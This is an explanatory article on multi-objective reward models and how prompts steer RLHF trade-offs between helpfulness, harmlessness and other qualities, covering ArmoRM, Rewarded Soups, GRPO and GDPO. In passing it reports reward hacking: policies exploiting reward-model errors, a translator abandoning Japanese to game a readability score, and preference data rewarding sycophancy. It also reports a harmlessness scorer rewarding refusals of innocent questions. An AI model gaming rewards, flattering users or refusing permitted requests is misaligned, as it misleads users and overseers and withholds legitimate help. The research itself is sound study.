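# Multi-objective reward models steered by prompts

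## What is a multi-objective reward model, and what can a prompt steer?

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers use its scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. A multi-objective reward model gives several scores, each for a separate quality, or objective, such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Training still requires a single number, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores, and that decision determines which quality takes priority when two conflict. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to let users make part of this decision by stating in the prompt how much each quality should count, without retraining the model.

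In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a policy to follow weights written in its prompt, then asked it "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the policy listed deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, bear and more. With all the weight on harmlessness, it answered "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." With an even split, it gave a list again, plus advice to check local law and get a licence. A hunter would want one of the lists, while a company running a homework service for children might well want the refusal. A single score ranks the three answers in the same order for everybody, without showing that anyone chose that order.

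The choice is hard to avoid because the scorers often disagree. Lee and colleagues took answers from a model that had not been optimised for helpfulness or harmlessness and checked how often a scorer for each quality ranked two answers in the same order. The scorers agreed on 26% of pairs, whereas unrelated scorers would agree on about 50%. Some of this conflict comes from the scorers themselves, which can reward something other than the quality they are named for. On one dataset, the harmlessness scorer rewarded refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.

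### How a single score trains a model

A language model fresh from pretraining predicts the next piece of text and does not reliably answer questions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. But written answers are expensive, and for tone or safety there is seldom one correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

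Reward models learn from those comparisons. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few lines. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B be p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as e raised to a score r, and divide top and bottom by e^r(A). The result is

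P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores both responses equally, it gives the human's choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

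The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the result. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written answers averaged zero. With several objectives, this means a raw score of 2 for helpfulness and a raw score of 2 for harmlessness may not reflect equally good performance.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the layer of a language model that predicts text with a small output layer, or head, that produces one number. A multi-objective version can be a set of separate reward models, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, or one shared network with several heads, as in *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025).

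InstructGPT's reward model had one head, which learned the ordering of objectives used in training, and users had no way to switch it to another. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but in the final evaluations they asked the labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They say the second ordering was what they really cared about, but training for it required design decisions they left to future work.

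The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can produce poor responses that score well by exploiting errors in the reward model.

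The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the current policy and raises the probability of those that score better than expected. It also clips each update so that no single step changes the policy much.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert, current practice follows pretraining with three kinds of training, and RLHF dominates one of them. The other two are instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

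### Preference vectors and the Pareto front

The simplest way to combine scores on several objectives into one number is a weighted sum, which has limits but is where most methods start. The weights form a preference vector, a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one and determine how much each objective counts. If helpfulness has weight 0.2 and harmlessness has weight 0.8, the scalar reward is 0.2 times the helpfulness score plus 0.8 times the harmlessness score.

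Liu and colleagues solve the objective above exactly. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An example with invented numbers shows how the weights and the KL penalty interact. Suppose the starting model gives the hunting list with probability 0.9 and the refusal with probability 0.1. The list scores 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, the refusal scores −1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and β is 1.

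- All weight on helpfulness: the best policy gives the list 99% of the time.
- An even split: both answers earn 0.5, so the policy stays at 90% list and 10% refusal.
- All weight on harmlessness: the policy refuses 69% of the time, and still gives the list in the other 31%.

Halving β raises that last refusal rate from 69% to 98%. The behaviour therefore depends on the starting model's tendencies and the strength of the penalty as well as the weights, and "80% harmless" does not mean that any particular behaviour will occur 80% of the time.

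Each preference vector leads to a policy with an average score on each objective. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on all objectives and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so no objective can improve unless another gets worse. A policy averaging 2 on both objectives dominates one averaging 1 and 1.5, but not one averaging 3 and 1.

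Nobody knows the true front for a real language model. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) notes that better data or a better algorithm could push it outward, so researchers compare fronts under one fixed training procedure. Some fronts are very short. When Lee and colleagues paired a general quality scorer with a scorer for the faithfulness of summaries, the two scorers ranked responses almost independently, and even policies trained separately for each weighting ended up close together.

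### Two costly ways to cover the front

The direct approach, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), combines the scores using a chosen preference vector and trains a policy on the result. Each new set of weights requires another training run and another copy of the model. Rame and colleagues stress that small changes in preference can change the solution a lot, so the grid of weights has to be fine. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five.

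Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, needs only one policy per objective. All the policies start from the same pretrained model, and each trains on a single reward. To serve a user, the developer averages their parameters, number by number, in the proportions the user wants:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ,

where θᵢ holds the parameters of the policy trained on objective i, and the λs are non-negative and sum to one. It is a little surprising that this works, since a neural network is far from linear in its parameters. The explanation Rame and colleagues offer is that fine-tuning from a shared start leaves the policies close together, in a region where averaging does no harm. It fails for networks trained from scratch.

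Their experiments support the method fairly well. They trained LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, to summarise text under two reward models, and measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point (smaller is better). The averaged policies narrowly lost to MORLHF on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and narrowly beat it on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), while requiring only two trained policies instead of a whole grid. The method's main weakness is that no training run optimises the in-between mixtures, so it relies on averaging to produce good ones.

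In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare methods by how many language models each has to train. MORLHF trains one per preference vector, Rewarded Soups trains one per objective, and a policy that takes the vector in its prompt needs only one. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training time was nearly proportional to this count. With two objectives, MORLHF took 101.94 GPU hours for eleven runs and Rewarded Soups took 18.53 for two, or about 9.3 hours per run in both cases. Lee and colleagues' single prompted policy took 8.95 hours.

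Zhang and colleagues report the opposite order for the two baselines, with 196 GPU hours for MORLHF and 400 for Rewarded Soups with three objectives. This is probably because their MORLHF figure covers only one or two weightings, since 400 hours for three policies is about 133 each. MORLHF needs little compute for a single trade-off, but covering all of them would take a prohibitive amount.

### Two places where a prompt can act

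A prompt can steer either the policy or the reward model. Both approaches go by names like "prompt-based preference control", so they are easy to confuse.

Steering the policy means giving the text to the model that writes the answer. Lee and colleagues put a preference tag, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful.", before the user's request. A tag can state weights, as this one does, or a target level, such as helpfulness 4 out of 5, which sets the degree of one quality but not how to trade it against the others. The policy has to learn what the tag means. During training, the program that computes the reward multiplies the harmlessness score by 0.8 and the helpfulness score by 0.2, so the policy gets the most reward when its answer suits the stated weights. The reward models are not given the tag. Zhang and colleagues strip the tags out before scoring because their reward model was not trained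 on text that contained them.

Steering the reward model means giving the text to the model that judges the answers. This is usually a language model acting as a judge, which Lambert calls generative reward modelling. Its input can include a principle, which is a criterion written in ordinary language. If the judge is given the three hunting answers and the principle "prefer the answer with the most usable information", the long list should win. If the principle is changed to "prefer the answer that keeps a beginner within the law", the list with the advice about licences should win. The answers are the same in both cases, and the principle is never given to the policy that wrote them.

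A tag changes the next answer, and anyone who can edit the prompt can use one. A principle changes only scores, so it affects users only once someone trains a policy on the new scores or uses them to pick the best of several sampled answers. Success with one is also no evidence of success with the other, since Lee and colleagues' policy follows weights well after training on reward models that accept no instructions.

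### What "without preference-specific training" excludes

Zhang and colleagues say their method needs no preference training in the supervised fine-tuning phase, so developers can start from ordinary published models. By contrast, methods such as Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fine-tune a model on answers labelled with their reward scores. The claim applies only to the policy's supervised stage, not to reinforcement learning or to the reward model, which still learns from labelled data.

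| Kind of training for the policy | Under "without preference-specific training" | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate policy for each preference vector | Excluded | MORLHF |
| A separate policy for each objective | Excluded | Rewarded Soups |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preference-labelled answers | Excluded (the core meaning) | RiC |
| Reinforcement learning on prompts with preference tags | Allowed, and usually required | Zhang and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
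| No training at all | Not implied | Tags given to an ordinary fine-tuned model |

The option in the last row would take by far the fewest resources, and Lee and colleagues tested it. They gave their tags to the supervised fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning, and its answers barely changed. A policy trained to follow tags covered a range four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives it had not trained on. They used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, as their base model, so a current model might respond more to the same tags.

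## How does one model learn to score several objectives?

A policy can learn to follow a tag such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful" only if its training includes separate scores for harmlessness and helpfulness. A single network can supply both. It reads the prompt and the response, and its final layer produces a long list of numbers that summarises them. In the simplest design, each head takes its own weighted sum of that list:

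score on objective j = wⱼ · h,

where h is the list and wⱼ holds the weights of head j.

Nearly all the computation happens before the heads. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, h has 4,096 numbers, so nineteen heads need only about 78,000 weights. Scoring nineteen objectives takes one pass through the shared network, or backbone, instead of nineteen. *LexReward*, a 2026 paper on judging legal answers, trained three separate reward models from a common backbone, then merged their parameters to avoid running three networks.

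The drawback is that all the heads depend on the same summary. If the backbone represents length strongly and accuracy weakly, every head will tend to reward length. When training adjusts the backbone to suit one objective, it also changes the numbers the other heads use.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) measured this interference in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. They then took the test items that at least one single-objective model got right. The mixed model, trained on both kinds of comparison, also got 57% of these items right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into the mixed model shifted its behaviour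 in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from the helpfulness model or the harmlessness model.

The retention figures probably overstate the damage. If two models guess at random on two-way choices, at least one of them will be right on 75% of the choices, and a third random guesser will be right on only half of those, even without interference. The mixed models also had a single head, so they had to express both objectives in one number. Separate heads would remove that constraint, but they wouldn't help with the shared neurons, which are in the backbone.

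One way to stop the interference is to freeze the backbone and train only the heads. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for ArmoRM, the best-known reward model of this kind, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Because the heads are linear, each one is a separate regression problem, so training one doesn't affect the others. But the heads can't recover information that the backbone doesn't represent.

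### Three training signals

If someone has rated each response, say from 0 to 4, the heads can learn to predict the ratings. This is regression, and its loss is the squared error summed over objectives:

loss = Σⱼ (scoreⱼ − ratingⱼ)².

Regression preserves the size of the difference between ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues point out that converting ratings into comparisons treats a pair rated 1 and 5 exactly like a pair rated 2 and 3. Regression also keeps a common scale across prompts. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another. This is a serious problem for target levels, because a request for "helpfulness 4" makes sense only if 4 means the same thing on every prompt.

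Regression doesn't capture how much raters disagree. If half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 2, which nobody chose. Regression also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4.

Classification avoids both problems. The head assigns a probability to each level, and training raises the probability of the level that the rater chose:

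loss = −Σⱼ log pⱼ(rated level).

*IntelliAsk* (2026) uses this loss for a reward model that judges research questions, with a small transformer head for each objective on top of a frozen language model. MOSLIM's reward model is also a classifier. A classification head can represent a split between levels 0 and 4 by assigning probability to both. However, the loss ignores the order of the levels. If the true level is 4 and the head gives it a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 is on level 3 or level 0. The probabilities also have to be converted back into a number before reinforcement learning can use them.

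The third signal is a pairwise comparison for each objective, using the Bradley-Terry loss once per head:

loss = −Σⱼ log σ(scoreⱼ(preferred on j) − scoreⱼ(rejected on j)).

The preferred response can differ between objectives. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) describes PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 pairs with one preference for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The list of animals to hunt could be preferred for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. Comparisons don't depend on how strict or generous a rater is, but they don't record how much better one response is than the other, and they leave each head with its own arbitrary scale. Ties can also disappear. When Wang, Dong and colleagues converted their helpfulness ratings into comparisons, they dropped the tied pairs and kept 7,221 of about 10,100.

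A reward model can be trained on ratings and comparisons together. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave one backbone a single head for overall preference, trained on comparisons, and several heads trained on ratings, then summed the two losses. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using about 20,000 rated responses, on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The rating heads reached 66.0% when trained alone and 79.9% when trained alongside the comparison head. On the harder RM-Bench, they rose from 52.0%, barely above guessing, to 64.4%.

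Their explanation is that comparisons are plentiful and good ratings are scarce, so the comparisons teach the backbone to separate good responses from bad ones and the rating heads benefit. Sharing a backbone can therefore help as well as harm. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a response's average rating score is at least

c × (overall score) − ε,

where c and ε are constants. The main condition is that the ratings and the overall preference correlate positively. This is reassuring about average quality, but it guarantees nothing about any single objective. A response can have a high average and still be unsafe, which is the case that matters most for steering.

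### When nobody rated an objective

Datasets seldom rate the same objectives, so a merged dataset has gaps. The usual remedy is to mask them:

loss = Σⱼ mⱼ (scoreⱼ − ratingⱼ)²,

where mⱼ is 1 if the response has a rating for objective j and 0 if it doesn't. A response from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, has ratings for five of ArmoRM's nineteen objectives. It trains those five heads and leaves the other fourteen alone. Filling the gaps with zeros would instead teach the honesty head that every HelpSteer response is dishonest.

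Even with masking, each head trains on a narrow range of data. ArmoRM's safety head learned only from BeaverTails, which has 30,000 examples labeled safe or unsafe, so its score for a history essay or a piece of code is an extrapolation.

### Who rated what, and on which scale

Three datasets cover most of the objectives that people try to steer. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to produce the ratings in *UltraFeedback*. Wang, Dong and colleagues hired people to rate theirs. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) built UltraSafety for *Controllable Preference Optimization* because UltraFeedback had no safety data.

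| Dataset | Raters | Objectives | Scale | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 1 to 5 | 63,967 prompts, four responses each |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 people in the US, at least three per response | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 0 to 4 | 10,681 prompts, two responses each |
| UltraSafety | GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 0 or 1 | 3,000 harmful prompts, four responses each |

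For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues drew the four responses from a pool of 17 models of varying strength. GPT-4 received a written description of every score, saw all four responses at once and gave a reason for each rating. The researchers then trained one reward model on the average of the ratings for the four objectives and another on a single overall rating. Across four sets of human judgements, the first was right 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. This small advantage may not come from rating the objectives separately, because GPT-4 saw only one response at a time when it gave the overall ratings.

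HelpSteer2 is much smaller and focuses on agreement between raters. It added two annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, kept the three ratings that agreed best, and eventually excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only 0.43, so those heads learn from noisier targets.

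The more careful annotation appears to have helped. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. The prompts and responses changed too, so not all of the gain comes from better ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that raters can disagree because of individual preference as well as misunderstanding. Filtering out these disagreements gives a cleaner average, but it also removes differences in preference, which are the reason for making a model steerable.

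UltraSafety, whose prompts each come with a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals), has the coarsest scale. GPT-4 marks each response as harmless or harmful, so a head trained on these labels can't learn that one harmful response is worse than another. PKU-SafeRLHF has a finer scale, with 19 categories of harm and three degrees of severity, according to *CleanRM* (2026).

Newer datasets haven't replaced these. *mR3* (2025) describes HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's 2025 successor to HelpSteer2, as about 40,000 human comparisons in 13 languages. Its coverage is much broader, but it records preferences between responses instead of ratings on five objectives. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, does however have separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness on 10,461 pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) changes how developers choose which responses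 to rate but keeps a 1-to-5 scale for instruction-following. In October 2026, *CleanRM* still used HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF as standard training data.

### ArmoRM and its gate

For ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), Wang, Xiong and colleagues combined eight datasets with about 585,000 examples and nineteen objectives. Five objectives came from HelpSteer, five from UltraFeedback (its four aspects plus an overall score) and five from a dataset about code. The other four were safety and three general quality scores. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar objectives separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different raters had followed different instructions.

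The backbone was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained as a single-score reward model. It stayed frozen, so fitting the nineteen heads took only linear regression, which ran on a CPU.

The scores had a problem, though. Most of them correlated strongly with verbosity, so any weighted sum with non-negative weights would favour long responses. The remedy was to subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective:

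adjusted scoreᵢ = scoreᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score.

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.9 on verbosity, while a short one scores 0.7 and 0.3. With λ at 0.5, subtracting half of each verbosity score gives adjusted scores of 0.35 and 0.55, so the short response now ranks higher. This blunt correction removes the average link between length and quality, including the part that exists because some questions need long answers.

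Next comes the gate, a small network that sets the weights. It takes the backbone's summary of the user's request, before any response, and produces nineteen non-negative weights that sum to one. The scalar reward is

R = Σᵢ gᵢ(prompt) × adjusted scoreᵢ.

The gate should put weight on correctness when a prompt asks for help with a maths problem, and on safety when a prompt invites dangerous content. The weights aren't labelled, so the gate learns them from ten datasets of comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss to make the preferred response score higher than the other.

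Since the weights are visible, ArmoRM is supposed to be easier to interpret than a single-score model, but the example that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published with their code makes this look doubtful. For the request "What are some synonyms for the word 'beautiful'?", the largest coefficient, 0.199, is for the complexity of computer code. The next largest in magnitude is for verbosity, at −0.109, which can be negative because of the correction, even though the gate's own weights can't. One likely reason for these odd weightings is that the gate is trained only to rank responses correctly. When heads overlap, many different weightings produce almost the same ranking, and training doesn't favour the one a person would find sensible.

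The gate adapts its weights to the request, but the user has no control over them. It learned a single weighting policy from everyone's pooled comparisons, so two people who send the same request get the same weights, even if their priorities differ. A phrase like "safety matters most to me" might shift the weights, since the gate's input is the whole request, but the gate was not trained to follow such phrases. In Directional Preference Alignment, a method from the same group, the user supplies the weights.

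### Where such models stand on benchmarks

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench in June 2024. The single-score model that supplied its backbone had scored 83.6, and a 340-billion-parameter reward model that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 scored 89.3. The official score includes a set of older tests at half weight. Wang, Dong and colleagues leave those tests out, which raises ArmoRM's score to 90.8 and their own model's to 92.0.

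ArmoRM scored about 11 points higher than its backbone on reasoning and 12 points higher on difficult chat, but 2.5 points lower on ordinary chat. It is hard to say how much of this comes from having separate objectives, because the gate trained on about a million comparisons, including many about mathematics and code, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no version with fixed weights.

A year later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues matched ArmoRM with a model of the same size, reporting a RewardBench score of 90.4 for both. They used 20,000 rated responses and 80,000 comparisons, about a sixteenth of ArmoRM's data. By then, the best models were scoring near the maximum on the first RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen prompts written by people and requires models to pick the best of more than two responses, so a score above 90 on the old test is a poor guide to performance on the new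 one.

Some models that judge text about images still use the gate's basic idea. The reward model in *Learning What Matters* (2026) selects and weights the relevant dimensions for each input, and ranks among the strongest open models on VL-RewardBench. *Pragma-VL* (2026) describes training heads for helpfulness and harmlessness first, then freezing them and training a final head to combine their scores.

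These benchmarks mostly test whether the combined score picks the better response. Steering also requires each head to measure its own objective, and a model can rank responses well overall even when several heads are poor. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) comes closer to testing this by checking reward models on six dimensions separately, with graded levels such as no, minor, moderate and severe harm. It finds that reward models often capture several of these dimensions poorly.

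### Objectives that measure nearly the same thing

Even accurate heads can't be traded off if they always agree. In HelpSteer2, the correlations between helpfulness and the other four ratings are very uneven (1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no linear relation):

| Objective | Correlation with helpfulness |
| --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 |

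Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so moving weight from helpfulness to correctness would reorder few responses. Among responses with the same helpfulness rating, correctness typically varies by only about 0.4 points on the five-level scale. The same annotators gave both ratings, so part of the correlation may come from their general impression of a response influencing both.

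Most of ArmoRM's scores tracked verbosity closely, even though human raters in HelpSteer2 barely associated length with helpfulness. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback may be part of the cause. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, note that these ratings follow length more strongly than the human scores in HelpSteer do.

Objectives with a low correlation don't necessarily conflict. If two qualities are independent, some responses will have plenty of both, and a policy can learn to produce those. To find conflicts, Tsoi and Dönmez counted how often two objectives favoured different responses to the same prompt. In HelpSteer, helpfulness disagreed with correctness on 2.7% of pairs and with coherence on 6.7%, but with brevity on 77.4%. They then trained policies with different weights on each pair of objectives, using a method that learns directly from comparisons without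 reinforcement learning. When helpfulness was paired with correctness or coherence, every weighting improved both objectives. Helpfulness and brevity showed a clean trade-off. They conclude that where objectives reinforce each other, a single well-trained model serves everybody, and offering users a way to adjust the balance "would be a false choice".

On freshly generated responses, ArmoRM's helpfulness scores correlated with its correctness scores at 0.98 and with its coherence scores at 0.91. The corresponding correlations for the human ratings in HelpSteer were 0.85 and 0.63. The comparison is loose because the responses differ, but it suggests that heads sharing a backbone can produce scores that are more strongly correlated than the ratings they were trained on. A set of nineteen heads would then be less steerable than that number suggests.

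The method worked less well on UltraFeedback. Every trained policy scored worse than its starting model on the second objective, even though helpfulness correlated at 0.81 to 0.88 with honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, which should have made joint gains easy. Much of the drop seems to have come from long, repetitive output, which sometimes ran to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez blocked repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on ArmoRM's 0-to-1 scale. Without an independent judge, they couldn't tell whether the responses had improved or ArmoRM just scores repetitive text lower.

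The most useful separate score may be one that correlates only weakly with the others. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes separate preference models for several criteria, and found this weak correlation for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. When the researchers fitted weights to predict which responses people preferred, only sycophancy got a negative weight, because the preferred responses were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. A single-score model trained on the same preferences would have learned to reward flattery, and its score would not have revealed this. With a separate score, a developer can set the weight to zero, or make it positive to discourage flattery, without collecting new feedback.

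## How do several scores become one reward?

Most methods use the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where rᵢ is the score on objective i and wᵢ is its weight. The formula looks easy to control, but a weight of 0.5 gives an objective half the influence only if all the scores vary by similar amounts.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose helpfulness scores typically differ by 10 points between responses to the same prompt, and harmlessness scores by 1 point. Response A scores 14 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and response B scores 9 and 3. With weights of 0.5 each, A's reward is 8 and B's is 6. A wins even though its lead on helpfulness is only half the typical difference, while B's lead on harmlessness is a full typical difference. Helpfulness has ten times the influence, so a user who asks for "50% harmless" gets closer to 9%. For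 equal influence, harmlessness would need a weight of about 0.91.

The same thing happens in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with each other. Training raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its advantage:

A = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R).

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when scores are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between a score and the advantage equals the score's standard deviation (how widely it spreads) divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two scores have standard deviations of 10 and 1, their correlations with the advantage are 0.995 and 0.0995.

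They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores, and the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese at all. One output was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

### Putting the scores on one scale

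The obvious remedy is to standardise each score:

z = (r − μ) / s,

where μ is the average score and s the standard deviation over some set of responses. If μ and s are fixed, subtracting μ has no effect on which response wins, and dividing by s is the same as using the weight w/s. Standardising is therefore a choice of weights, and it depends on whose responses supply the spread. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the current batch, standardising two auxiliary rewards before adding them with weights of up to 0.1. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists a version with running averages, and also min-max scaling, (r − min) / (max − min). Min-max scaling is more fragile because one extreme response squeezes all the others together.

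Ranking avoids the problem of extreme scores. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) sort the responses to a prompt and give the best an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values between them. With eight responses, the advantages of neighbouring responses are always 0.57 apart, whether their scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. The argument for this is that Bradley-Terry training teaches a reward model which response is better, but much less reliably by how much. Choi and colleagues tested ranking only with a single reward, where it generally beat GRPO. Ranking several objectives separately would give them all the same spread, but a slightly rude answer could then lose as much as a dangerous one.

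A third approach changes the shape of the scale. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each score with

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a response to the same prompt that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a judge prefers the response to this reference, so u is the log of that probability. Well below the reference, an extra point of r adds nearly a point of u. Well above it, an extra point adds almost nothing.

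Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β at 1, training on raw scores favours the better one by a factor of 10, even though few people would notice the difference. With the transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. The reference has to suit the prompt. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, performance was worse than with raw scores.

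### Normalising each reward within a group

GRPO has another weakness when it adds rewards before normalising. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the other response earns both rewards instead, the advantages don't change, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference between the responses' total rewards.

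Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), standardises each reward within the group before adding:

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ, where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean of rᵢ) / (group standard deviation of rᵢ).

When each reward is normalised separately within the group, the response that earns both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41 instead of 0.71. A further normalisation across the batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed the separate normalisation within the group and tested it on translation. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the GRPO policy's translations to the original Llama model's 35.6% of the time, and those of the separately normalised policy 68.8% of the time.

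Under GDPO, rewards that trade off exactly still cancel out. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example in which three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and they say GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. That is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero, as in GRPO.

In the GDPO paper's experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. The paper trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to solve maths problems correctly within 4,000 tokens (word pieces). On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the model reached 29.4% accuracy with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers ran over the limit with GDPO (6.5% against 10.8%). An independent comparison, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to GDPO. It trained models of four sizes to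 write code with seven rewards. GDPO roughly tied with GRPO at the three smaller sizes and led by 1.6 points at 7 billion parameters. CorrGRPO's own method beat both on average at every size. It keeps the ordinary weighted sum and changes only the number that GRPO divides by.

Normalising within a group has a drawback for steering, because the exchange rate between objectives changes from prompt to prompt. If someone asks for a soup recipe, every response might score between 0.98 and 0.99 on harmlessness. GDPO stretches that gap until it counts as much as the difference between a good recipe and a bad one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves, for a single reward, that dividing by a small spread amplifies noise in training, and the same should hold for each reward in GDPO. *BalCapRL* (2026) points out that under separate normalisation, two responses with the same weighted sum can get different advantages.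 The paper treats this as useful extra detail, but it also means the policy no longer maximises the weighted sum the user asked for.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

A common objection to weighted sums is that they can't reach some trade-offs, even when the scores are well scaled. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the Pareto front curves inwards, maximising a weighted sum always leads to one of its ends.

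Suppose three answers to the earlier question about animals to hunt have these invented scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: a plain list (1, 0), a refusal (0, 1), and a cautious list with legal advice (0.4, 0.4). If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weights give the cautious list the highest sum, although neither of the other answers dominates it.

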